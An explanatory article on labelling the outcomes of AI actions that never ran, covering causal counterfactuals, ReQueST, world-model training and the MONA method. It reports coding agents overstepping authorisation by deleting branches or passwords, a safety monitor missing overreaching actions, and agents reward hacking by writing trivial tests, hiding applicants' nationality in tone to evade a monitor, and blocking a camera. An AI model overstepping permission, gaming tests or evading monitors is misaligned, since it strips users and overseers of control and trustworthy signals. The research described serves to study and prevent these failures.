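# Labelling the outcomes of actions an AI only imagined

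## What a label for an imagined outcome can mean

In machine learning, a label is a verdict or score that someone gives to a piece of an AI system's behaviour, such as "the answer was correct", "the manoeuvre was dangerous" or "the command should not have run". Developers use labels to train and test systems. Usually the behaviour took place, and the labeller can look at what resulted. But sometimes the action never happened, as when a robot practises inside a learned simulator, an assistant writes out a plan that nobody follows, or a safety check stops a command just before it runs. The labeller then has to judge how the action would have turned out, with no actual outcome to check that judgement against.

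The difficulty is much older than AI. A doctor who treats a patient never learns how the patient would have done without treatment, and statisticians have spent decades working out what the doctor can still conclude. Their terms apply to AI systems with little change.

### Forty branches

A software team keeps its code in a repository on a shared server. The repository has a main version and about sixty branches, which are separate lines of work that programmers can later merge into the main version or abandon. A programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that can run commands by itself, to tidy up the repository. The agent finds the forty branches that nobody has changed for three months and proposes a command to delete them from the server, but a reviewer stops it.

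The case is fictional, but it closely resembles a real one from an internal incident log, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which explains the safety checks in the company's coding agent. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it issued a command to delete branches on the server.

The rule by which the agent chooses its next action is its *policy*; here that is a language model plus its instructions. The run so far, meaning the situations the agent met and what it did in each, is a *trajectory*. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes the trajectory of a language-model agent as

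τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y],

where s₀ is the situation at the start, each a is an action drawn from the policy, each o is what the agent's tools returned, and y is a score for the outcome. The deletion has an a but no o, and no y follows from it. Whatever anyone writes in those empty places is imagination. When a simulator, a model or a written plan supplies the whole sequence, the result is an *imagined trajectory*.

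The people and programs around the agent have names too. The reviewer is the *overseer*, a role that a group or a trusted model can also fill. The program that held the command back until the reviewer had seen it is a *monitor*. To find out what the deletion would have done, the team could query a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action in a given situation. And if the team saves the reviewer's verdicts for a few months, it can train a *reward model* on them, which then scores new proposals when no reviewer is around. (A language or vision model that gives the verdicts itself, in a person's place, is a *judge model*.)

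Suppose the reviewer logs the deletion as "harmful". The *ground truth* for that label, the fact it should match, is what the deletion would have done, which nobody can observe. Running the command now would show its effect, but would also cause the loss the reviewer wanted to prevent. Running it next week would not reliably show what it would have done originally, because by then a colleague may have merged one of the branches, or copied one to a laptop after hearing about the near miss.

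### Two outcomes, one of them seen

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives the classic statement of the problem, building on the statistician Donald Rubin's work from 1974. A unit u might be a patient or a school class, and here it is this repository on this afternoon. Each action one could take on the unit has its own potential outcome: Y_delete(u) if the command runs, and Y_block(u) if the reviewer stops it. The effect of the deletion is the difference, Y_delete(u) − Y_block(u). We can observe only one of these outcomes, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

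He gives two ways around it. The "scientific" solution is to assume that something stays the same. A person who flicks a switch and sees the lamp come on concludes that it would otherwise have stayed dark, which is reasonable unless the lamp has been turning on and off by itself. For the branches, the team could copy the repository and run the command on the copy, assuming that the copy responds as the original would have. That assumption is fairly safe for the files but less so for the people, because no colleague will look for a branch in the copy.

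The other, "statistical" solution compares averages across many units instead of finding the effect on a single one. A company that had allowed such deletions in some repositories and stopped them in others could estimate the average harm they caused, but it would learn little about these forty branches. Holland insists that both solutions depend on assumptions that usually can't be tested.

Simulators and test copies belong with the first solution. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would do from records made under another one, belongs with the second. Reviewers do not stop commands at random, so a monitored agent's records contain outcomes only for commands that someone judged fit to allow. This problem is known as selective labels.

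For a coding agent, Y_delete(u) is also usually a distribution rather than a single number, because language-model policies are partly random. Shah's method changes one step of a recorded run and lets the agent carry on from there. Because each continuation can differ, the method repeats it many times and reports a distribution of outcomes with confidence intervals. After deleting the branches, the agent might notice that one was still in use and restore it, or go on to delete the old releases as well. An accurate label for the deletion would therefore give the probability of loss, which "harmful" conveys only roughly.

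### The usual case and this case

"What if the agent had deleted the branches?" can be a hypothetical question about what tends to happen when an agent does this in a repository of this sort. It can also be a question about a *counterfactual outcome*, meaning what would have happened in this repository that afternoon, given everything now known about it. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, calls the first kind of question prospective and the second retrospective. Experiments can in principle answer prospective questions, but perhaps no experiment can answer retrospective ones, since nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment.

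Pearl's procedure for the retrospective kind has three steps, which the branch example can illustrate with made-up numbers. Suppose that in one repository out of ten, a batch of old branches like this one includes the only copy of work that somebody still wants.

1. **Abduction: infer the hidden facts from what happened.** The morning after the block, a colleague back from leave asks for a review of one of the forty branches. Suppose such a request turns up in 60% of the repositories that do hold wanted work and in 10% of those that don't. The probability that this repository holds some rises from 10% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%.
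2. **Action: change the one thing in question.** The command now runs. Everything else stays as it was, including what the colleague's message revealed.
3. **Prediction: work out what follows.** The server deletes the branches and, let us say, keeps no backup. The probability of a real loss is 40%.

The answer to the hypothetical is still 10%. If the reviewer had checked the branches and found them all already merged, the counterfactual answer would have been zero, but the hypothetical answer would still have been 10%. Both labels would be right, but a dataset that mixes them will make its labellers look careless when they were answering different questions.

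*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives a starker example. A fire needs a match and oxygen, and two fair coins decide independently whether each is present. Striking a match produces a fire half the time. If there is no fire, one of the four equally likely combinations is ruled out, and only one of the remaining three has oxygen, so the chance that a match would have started a fire is one third. If a single coin decides both, the chance is zero, because no fire means no oxygen either. Striking matches in an experiment would still produce a fire half the time. Pearl applies the point to reinforcement learning, the training of a policy by trial and error, where it is easy to infer wrongly that an action that usually works would have worked in a particular case. In a game of guessing a fair coin, each guess wins half the time, but a player who has just won knows that the other guess would have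 lost.

Abduction is the step labellers are most likely to skip, and judge models have tended to skip it too. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave language models short programs with a hidden random value, showed them one run, and asked what the output would have been for a different input with the hidden value unchanged. In a control version, they disclosed the value. Accuracy was 25 to 40% lower when the models had to infer it, even for systems as capable as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Both are now old models, and the gap may have shrunk. Whatever the model, several hidden values fit the observed run in many of the programs, so the correct answer is a set of outputs. A reviewer labelling the branches can face the same ambiguity, with two or three stories equally consistent with everything the reviewer knows.

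### Three questions in one label

The reviewer's "harmful" still runs several judgements together. Pearl's 2013 paper gives the standard formula for the expected utility of an action x,

EU(x) = Σ P(Yₓ = y) · U(y),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. The first factor is a *prediction*: how likely each outcome would be if x were done. The second is a *valuation*: how good or bad that outcome is. A reviewer who sees a 40% chance of losing one week's work and a reviewer who sees a 4% chance of losing ten weeks' work will give the deletion the same score, and nobody reading the score can tell that they disagree about nearly everything. More information about the server's backups would help with the first factor and do nothing for the second.

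Valuing an outcome also requires something to compare it with. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures the harm of an action by how much better off the person would have been under some default action, counting only the cases where the default would have been better. Its example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so their outcome records look the same. But treatment 1 kills nobody who would have lived without it, while 10% of all patients given treatment 2 die from it when they would have survived untreated.

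Whether deleting the forty branches counts as harmful depends on the default. The deletion may well be harmful compared with leaving them alone, but it does almost no harm if the programmer was going to delete them by hand on Friday anyway. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds the condition that the result must also fall below some default level of utility, so losing a branch of idle experiments might be worse than keeping it and still not count as harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out how an action can beat its alternative on average and still leave a large share of individuals worse off. Similarly, deleting the branches could save everyone a few minutes of sorting through the repository, while one person may lose a month of work.

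In practice, overseers usually score a measurable proxy for what they care about. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes how datasets do this, for example by using the cost of a patient's care in place of the patient's medical need. The number of deleted commits (saved changes to the code) would be a similar proxy for lost work, and a poor one if most of the commits only corrected typos.

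The formula leaves out permission, meaning whether the agent had the authority to do what it did. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent lists them, but also archives and deletes some. She checks and finds that nothing important is gone. The agent still overstepped, and a label that records only damage would not show that. In the paper's tests of four 2026 models on 286 tasks, agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2% of runs, and 36.6% of those cases came from tasks where the unauthorised action did no direct harm.

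So deleting the branches can be harmless but unauthorised, for example if they were all merged long ago but the request to "tidy up" came from one programmer, who may have meant only the copies on her own machine. The deletion can also be authorised but harmful, for example if the team lead writes "delete these forty from the server, I've checked" but has overlooked a branch that holds the only copy of a fix.

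Unlike the other two questions, the question of permission does not depend on the imagined outcome. A labeller can answer it from what the programmer wrote and what she would say if asked, even though the command never ran. But people seldom write much. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents innocent requests, including one to tidy up a directory that held the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four products they tried deleted the passwords. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the requests explicitly stated their scope, but it overstepped 17.1% of the time on the same tasks without that statement. A labeller who has only the bare request has to infer what the programmer permitted, as the agent did.

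### Simulators, plans and monitors

Labels for imagined outcomes come up mainly in three kinds of work, and a different question is the hard one in each.

In model-based reinforcement learning, a policy practises inside a learned world model, which is cheaper and safer than practising on a real robot or a real road. The hard part is prediction. The goal is often easy to score once the outcome is known (the cup is on the shelf or it isn't), and permission rarely matters because simulated actions don't affect anyone's property. But Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, point out that a simulated run is only as reliable as the model that produced it. Beyond accuracy over one step, they require that long runs stay coherent, that a change of action changes the predicted future in a sensible direction, and that the result obeys the laws of the domain. A model can meet any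 one of these requirements and fail the others. For example, a convincing video of a robot arm putting the cup on the shelf is useless as a label if the model would have shown the cup getting there whatever the arm did.

Reward models for plans start with an overseer who reads proposals and says which is better. Suppose an assistant offers two ways to move a customer database: one risks an hour's outage, and the other takes two engineers two weeks. Forecasting is difficult here too, but even with a perfect forecast of both plans, two sensible managers could choose differently. Valuation is therefore harder than forecasting or permission, at least when a plan trades one person's interests against another's. Permission is less of a worry, because showing someone a plan is a way of asking for it, and people do seem to use the opportunity to refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in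 Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, against 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. We can't tell from these figures whether those users doubted the forecast or disliked the aim.

In agent monitoring, judging whether a user has permitted an action is harder than recognising that the action is dangerous. The default rules of Claude Code's automatic monitor, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, list the deletion of remote branches among destructive actions, but consent can't be listed in this way. When Anthropic tested the monitor on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted, it let 17% of them through, a rough figure because that is only about nine actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for consent to the action.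 A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, is not permission to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic's later work separates these questions more clearly. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the monitor now receives the repository's current state, which helps it predict the outcome. When Anthropic had a model re-grade real sessions in mid-2026, it used two separate scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The forty branches would score low for explicitness whatever they contained, but someone would have to check their contents before scoring severity.

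## Generating imagined behaviour and choosing what to show the overseer

An overseer who wants to teach a system about danger in general needs many examples, and past records are unlikely to supply them. A driving company's logs may contain thousands of hours of ordinary traffic and no footage of a car going over a cliff. A reward model trained only on those logs could predict any reward at the cliff's edge. Ordinary reinforcement learning collects the missing examples by letting the car go over the cliff until the policy learns to avoid it, which is acceptable in a video game but not with a real car.

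Developers can instead build a world model from existing recordings, use it to generate a clip of the car heading for the edge, and ask a person to label the clip. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm based on this idea called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization".

### ReQueST step by step

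The method assumes that the overseer can tell good behaviour from bad on sight, that nobody has managed to write this knowledge down as a formula, and that the overseer's time is scarce.

1. **Fit a world model on past data.** The model estimates how likely each starting situation is, and how likely each next situation is given the current one and the action. Multiplied together, these give the probability of a whole trajectory, p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) · Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).
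2. **Synthesise trajectories.** An optimiser adjusts the situations and actions in a candidate trajectory until it scores as high as possible on a measure of usefulness.
3. **Ask for labels.** The overseer marks each transition, meaning one step from a situation to the next, as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. **Fit an ensemble of reward models.** Several neural networks (four in the experiments) learn from the same labels but start from different random weights. Their average gives a probability for each class, and each class has a fixed value, so the predicted reward is R̂ = Σ p(c) · R_c.
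5. **Repeat from step 2** until the overseer is satisfied, then deploy.

In one experiment, the class values were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A step that the ensemble rates 70% good, 20% neutral and 10% unsafe is worth 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3, so the agent does better by avoiding it.

ReQueST deploys the learned reward model with *model-predictive control*, which needs no separately trained policy. The controller tries out sequences of actions in the world model, adds up the predicted rewards for each, executes the start of the best sequence in the real world, and then plans again from the resulting state.

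The first step, collecting data to train the world model, can itself be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues used random actions, which may lead to the states that the method is supposed to avoid. They accept this risk because one world model can serve many tasks, and they suggest recordings of careful experts or of past accidents as an alternative.

### What to ask about

Each query solves the problem

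τ_query = argmax over τ of [ J(τ) + λ · log p(τ) ].

Here J is the usefulness of having the trajectory labelled, log p(τ) is its log-likelihood under the world model (higher for more realistic trajectories), and λ sets how much realism counts. Ideally J would be how much the label improves the final agent, but nobody can compute that for a realistic task, so ReQueST uses four substitutes and makes a separate query for each. The last column below describes the clips each substitute produced in a car racing game.

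| Usefulness score | Error it can expose | Typical clip |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the reward models | Cases that the labels so far leave undecided | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | Bad or pointless behaviour that the reward model rates as good | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Lowest predicted reward | Dangers missing from the data, and harmless behaviour rated as dangerous | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
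| Novelty, or distance from earlier examples | Regions where the reward models agree only because no label lies nearby | The car stands still |

The first score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each network's probabilities from the ensemble's mean, averaged over all steps and networks. The divergence is zero when the two match.

A navigation task illustrates the second score. The agent started in the lower left of a map, and its few demonstrations all led up and to the right, towards the goal. The early reward models predicted even higher reward further in that direction, so an agent deployed with one of them would have headed well past the goal to the far corner. The first high-reward queries landed in that corner, and the user labelled them neutral. After a few more rounds, such queries clustered inside the goal.

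When Reddy and colleagues removed one score at a time, how much performance fell depended on the task. In the racing game, dropping the lowest-reward queries hurt most, because the car rarely leaves the road unless something steers it off. In a digit-reading task, choosing queries for novelty helped at first but later wasted queries on similar-looking images.

A learning algorithm that synthesises its questions can need far fewer of them than one that picks from existing recordings. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) describes how large the difference can be. Suppose a straight line on a plane separates safe points from unsafe ones. If the algorithm may ask about any point, its error can shrink exponentially with the number of questions, roughly because each new question can test the middle of the region still in doubt, whereas the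 error shrinks only polynomially if the algorithm must choose from a fixed pool. Real boundaries between safe and unsafe are more complicated than a straight line, and there is no general theory yet of which problems gain this much.

### Informative or realistic

A clip chosen only for its usefulness can be too unrealistic for the overseer to label. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one clip has a usefulness of 5 and a log-likelihood of −40, and another has a usefulness of 2 and a log-likelihood of −10. If λ, the weight on log-likelihood, is below 0.1, the optimiser picks the first clip, which may show a car dissolving into the grass. Above 0.1, it picks the second, which is less useful but easy for any viewer to follow.

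The problem is older than world models. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) explains that learning algorithms pick points in a space of numerical features, while people label actual pictures or sentences. Much of that space doesn't correspond to any picture, so people can't label it.

Reddy and colleagues found that the best λ differed by task. For handwritten digits, an intermediate value worked best. On the navigation map, they compared only the two extremes, and ignoring realism (λ = 0) was essential. In the racing game, the opposite extreme, where every frame has to follow from the world model's prediction, worked best. With a finite λ, however high, the racing clips were incomprehensible until the researchers added other constraints, such as starting each clip from a real frame. Their explanation is that unrealistic queries help when deployment will differ a lot from training, and otherwise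 mostly confuse the labeller.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the single setting with separate treatments of two kinds of uncertainty. It is optimistic about uncertain rewards, so it seeks out clips whose value is in doubt, and pessimistic about uncertain transitions, so it avoids clips where the world model may be wrong. This seems better than a single setting, since an overseer can resolve doubt about rewards by looking at the clip but usually can't resolve doubt about transitions that way. A drawback is that the method tends to avoid most of the states nobody has visited, because the world model is unsure about them.

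### What the first experiments tested

All of ReQueST's 2019 results used simulated users, programs that read the correct label off the true state. When transferred to changed environments, the reward models achieved at least twice the final performance of earlier methods, which had collected labels only for behaviour in the training environment. On the navigation map, the agent trained in the corner furthest from a trap and then started right beside it. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines identified no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

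That result is weaker evidence about imagined danger than it seems, because the researchers wrote the map's world model by hand. They also limited each query to one step and set λ to zero, so the optimiser could place the agent at any point and request a label, even inside a trap that no recording had reached. The experiment tests whether the method chooses queries well, but not whether a learned model could have represented the trap. ReQueST also beat the baselines in the racing game, using a learned model, but the recordings of random driving there included plenty of grass. The advantage also depended on a change of environment. When the digit and navigation agents stayed in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse.

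### Contractors, apples and a cliff

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried the method with real people. Their agent saw a 3D arena in the first person and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere and not fall off. Their recordings, about 10 million frames, trained the world model. Labelling took another 10 person-hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a *reward sketch*, a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment, instead of choosing between three classes. The curve rose as an apple came closer and dropped to the minimum as soon as the agent got too near the edge. The first 500 sketches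 covered random behaviour, and the other 200 covered clips that the optimiser had made to maximise or minimise predicted reward.

The sketches mattered because, with the original method's three-way labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. This was partly because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. A sketch also gives credit for getting closer to an apple.

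With sketches, the agent ate about two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, and every fall during training was a mistake by a contractor who was exploring. More careful contractors could have brought the number close to zero.

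In a second version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks determined the standard agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart and ignored the apples. ReQueST's agent got its rewards from the sketches, so moving the blocks did not increase its reward, and it was the only agent that could do the task.

The labels were not enough on their own, though. Because the sketches rewarded being close to an apple, the best strategy was to walk up to one and stay there. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a hand-written bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or below within 15 steps, as it would when an eaten apple vanished. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by approaching an apple, turning sharply away and looking back. The researchers also chose the reward model's settings by checking how well the agent did in the "real"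 arena, which they admit would not be possible when the aim is to avoid real trials.

### Training inside world models since 2025

Both studies are now outdated, mainly because their world models were so weak. Planning was also slow. Rahtz and colleagues' controller imagined 128 futures every time it planned, so an episode of about 15 seconds took 15 minutes on 50 machines. Newer systems usually imagine futures beforehand to train a policy that can then run without imagining them. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), for example, improves a policy entirely on imagined trajectories scored by a learned reward model.

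*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied this to a robot arm whose policy takes camera images and a written instruction. From one starting image, the policy acts for up to 40 steps in a video world model. GPT-4o, now an old model, judges from the resulting clip whether the arm completed the task. The policy makes eight attempts per task, and training weights each attempt by (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

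This arithmetic makes false successes expensive. If the judge wrongly passes one of eight failed attempts, that attempt gets a weight of about +2.5 and the others about −0.35 each, so the training pushes hardest towards the mislabelled one. Even so, the policies improved on a real arm:

| Task (success on the real robot) | Imitation of demonstrations | Training in a hand-built simulator | World-Gymnast |
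|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The hand-built simulator included copies of these four tasks, but World-Gymnast's training set did not. A judge model that can label every clip also removes much of the reason to ration labels as carefully as ReQueST does. Researchers instead have to choose what the policy should practise. Sharma and colleagues got further gains, measured inside the world model, by training on new instructions and on images with distracting objects added. They warn that the method fails when a starting image is too unlike the world model's training data, and that the judge sometimes labels failures as successes.

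*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains the labeller and the simulator together. The simulator is a video model with a small component that predicts success or failure from the same internal representation that produces the frames. After each round of training, the policy acts on the real robot, and its successes and failures are added to the simulator's data. Over two rounds, successes at placing a cup rose from 4 in 30 attempts to 11 and then 15, and successes at pushing a cube into a dustpan rose from 8 to 12 and then 16.

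In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a person both generates and labels the imagined behaviour. The person first plays the racing game inside the learned simulator, driving onto the grass on purpose. Five minutes of play replaced ReQueST's optimiser, which in the paper's rerun took over three minutes to produce each 50-step clip and about four hours to produce enough for its best model. The human-made clips were more varied. They also seemed to give a better driver, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.06). The person then compares pairs of clips and says whether each was safe. Preferences based on safety count for more in training than those based on speed. With these reasons included, the car went onto the grass significantly less often but also scored lower, because it slowed down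 for bends.

### What people can recognise and models can draw

All of these methods assume that the world model can show a given state on screen and that someone who sees it can judge its value correctly.

People do well at the first part when the danger is visible, but their remaining mistakes are harmful. When Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately scrambled 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road, it did little harm to the version with safety reasons. For pairs with a dangerous clip, the same version still partly worked with up to 10% of the answers wrong, but failed beyond 15%. An overseer with limited time should therefore double-check only the clips that contain danger.

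Even careful people mislabel outcomes when the generated images are poor. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors saw apples blur, shimmer and vanish. They were told to draw zero when they could not tell what was happening and to treat a half-visible apple as absent, so some labels described the image rather than the state it represented. Models used as judges also mislabel outcomes. When Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-VL, a small open model, to assess their generated clips, it matched the true outcome 84% of the time on two tasks but only 58% on a third, where the built-in predictor reached 90%.

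A correct valuation can also mislead the reward model if the clip is false. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of two imagined routes through a maze, one of which reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall. A person asked which route is better may well choose the short one, and the reward model then learns to favour the simulator's mistake. RENEW instead has the overseer judge which clip is more physically plausible and uses the answers to correct the world model. It selects clips where the world model is uncertain, which the pessimistic method avoids. In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 such answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. The answers came from a program that knew the maze, so real people may do worse. Building a world model from scratch this way took about a million answers to do as well as a thousand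 recorded moves.

Some harms do not show on a screen. Reddy and colleagues mention public transit and long courses of drug treatment, where a person could watch the whole trajectory and still not know whether it was good.

The second part of the assumption is weaker. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) tested a world model whose training data never showed the robot entering a failure region. When the imagined robot reached that region, the next frames showed it somewhere safe. An overseer who judged that clip accurately would label the approach harmless. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses the same weakness by adjusting a robot's safety filter in response to the world model's errors.

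Near misses are especially hard to generate. Liu and colleagues found that video models often show the gripper picking up an object it would in fact have narrowly missed, because most robot recordings are of successes. On three tasks, the generated clip ended in the true outcome only 54% to 66% of the time, where chance is 50%. After they added recordings of attempts that almost worked, it did so at least 90% of the time.

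Two other results suggest the opposite. Rahtz and colleagues retrained their whole system after removing every recording in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, and the agent was about as safe as before. Kazantzidis and colleagues cut their recordings from 600 to 25. The resulting world model could barely draw a bend, but the car still mostly stayed on the road.

The difference probably comes from whether the danger is visible in advance. The contractors marked the agent down for getting *near* the edge, and safe recordings contain plenty of views of the edge from a few steps away, so the model never had to generate the fall itself. Grass is likewise visibly green long before the car reaches it, and the driving got much worse when the researchers changed the colours of both grass and road. By contrast, a gripper that closes a centimetre to the left looks almost the same as one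 that closes in the right place, though the outcomes are opposite. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the grip opens, and deleting forty branches is similar.

For such cases the world model needs recordings of failures, which have to be collected cheaply. Rahtz and colleagues suggest dropping plastic cups and hoping that the model generalises to porcelain. Liu and colleagues let the policy fail on a real table. After the first round of training, the policy had learned to move the gripper in front of the cube, a mistake that the world model did not represent properly. The next round produced more precise pushing only after Liu and colleagues added recordings of the new policy's real attempts.

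## Judging a plan by foresight or after a simulated outcome

Some proposals reach the overseer without a clip of what would follow. For example, a coding agent may describe a series of changes in a few paragraphs, or a shopping assistant may recommend a television. The overseer can score the plan, or a single step of it, on what it seems likely to lead to. Alternatively, the overseer can first have a simulator produce an outcome, such as the changes breaking the login page or the television arriving without a feature the customer needed, and score that outcome.

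When overseers score a plan on how promising it seems, a system that learns from their scores gets better at writing plans that sound promising. Scoring the outcome instead may lead the system to reach high-scoring outcomes by a route nobody wanted. Two papers from 2025 each start from one of these failures, and they recommend opposite remedies.

### Reward for one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue for judging a plan by foresight. They want to avoid *reward hacking*, where an agent gets a high reward in a way its designer would not want. They worry most about hacks that need two or more steps, none of which would earn the reward alone, because each step can look innocent.

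Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such hacks. It trains the agent to choose the action a that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[ γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ],

where r is the reward for a step, γ is a discount on later rewards and E is the average over what might happen next. Every later reward counts towards the present action, so training strengthens whatever early action set up a large reward at the end. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", drops the later terms and maximises

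rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a).

The first term is the immediate reward for the step. The second is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to give this approval without observing what the step led to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that made sense to the overseer.

In one of the paper's experiments, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the reward for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the code. Suppose, with made-up scores, that easy tests and demanding tests are equally correct and each earn 0.09. The agent's program then earns 1.0 for passing all of the easy tests, or 0.6 for passing 60% of the demanding ones. Ordinary training credits the first step with 1.09 if the tests were easy and 0.69 if they were demanding, so the agent learns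 to write easy tests. MONA credits the first step with 0.09 in both cases, so training doesn't favour easy tests, even if the overseer has never thought of this trick.

Farquhar and colleagues prove the general version with a diagram of which quantities influence which. An ordinary agent can gain by controlling any later state or reward, but a MONA agent can gain only by controlling the current state, the current reward and the approval.

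### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The researchers tested the method in three small environments, each with a hack they could recognise. Both kinds of training received the same rewards, so any difference between them came from whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

The first environment was the coding task. Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then a solution. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on held-out tests. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

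In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it had hidden that information in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio as very low, and warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

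The third environment is a grid called Camera Dropbox, where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original paper's published data that the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

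Results from a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, were inconclusive. The ordinary agents tried several ways of colluding, including hints coded into their opening bids, but settled on none, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

### What the approval may depend on

Nothing in the formula stops an overseer from running a plan to the end and calling the result "approval", which would turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

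1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally, and approves the step if it would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The overseer leaves the prediction to someone better at it, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and goes by the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator and the overseer goes by the result.
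6. The agent finishes the task in the real world.

The main experiments used the second option, and the researchers expect it to be the right choice in many cases. The third can already go wrong in the loan task, where traders in a prediction market might notice the code hidden in a summary and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why the price was high.

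Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the fourth construction. They froze a copy of the decision-making model, let it finish each loan case from the agent's summary, and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to put nationality back into the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy's decisions followed the tone. The fifth construction still offers some protection, because an agent that has been trained only in a simulator has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.

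Since no person can approve every step of a long training run, a model will usually have to learn the approval from examples. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox. Two simple classifiers estimated the probability that a step belonged to the intended behaviour and the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the difference between them served as the approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the task properly in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath warns that the absence of hacking may not be evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at almost everything has few chances to hack. The run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most versions only once. With longer training, the agent might become competent again, but it might also start hacking.

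### Good steps that look bad

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer approving moves one at a time would probably have marked it down, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA could hardly have learned it. They regard this as a tradeoff of the method, which keeps the agent from learning strategies that nobody understands, whether harmful or excellent.

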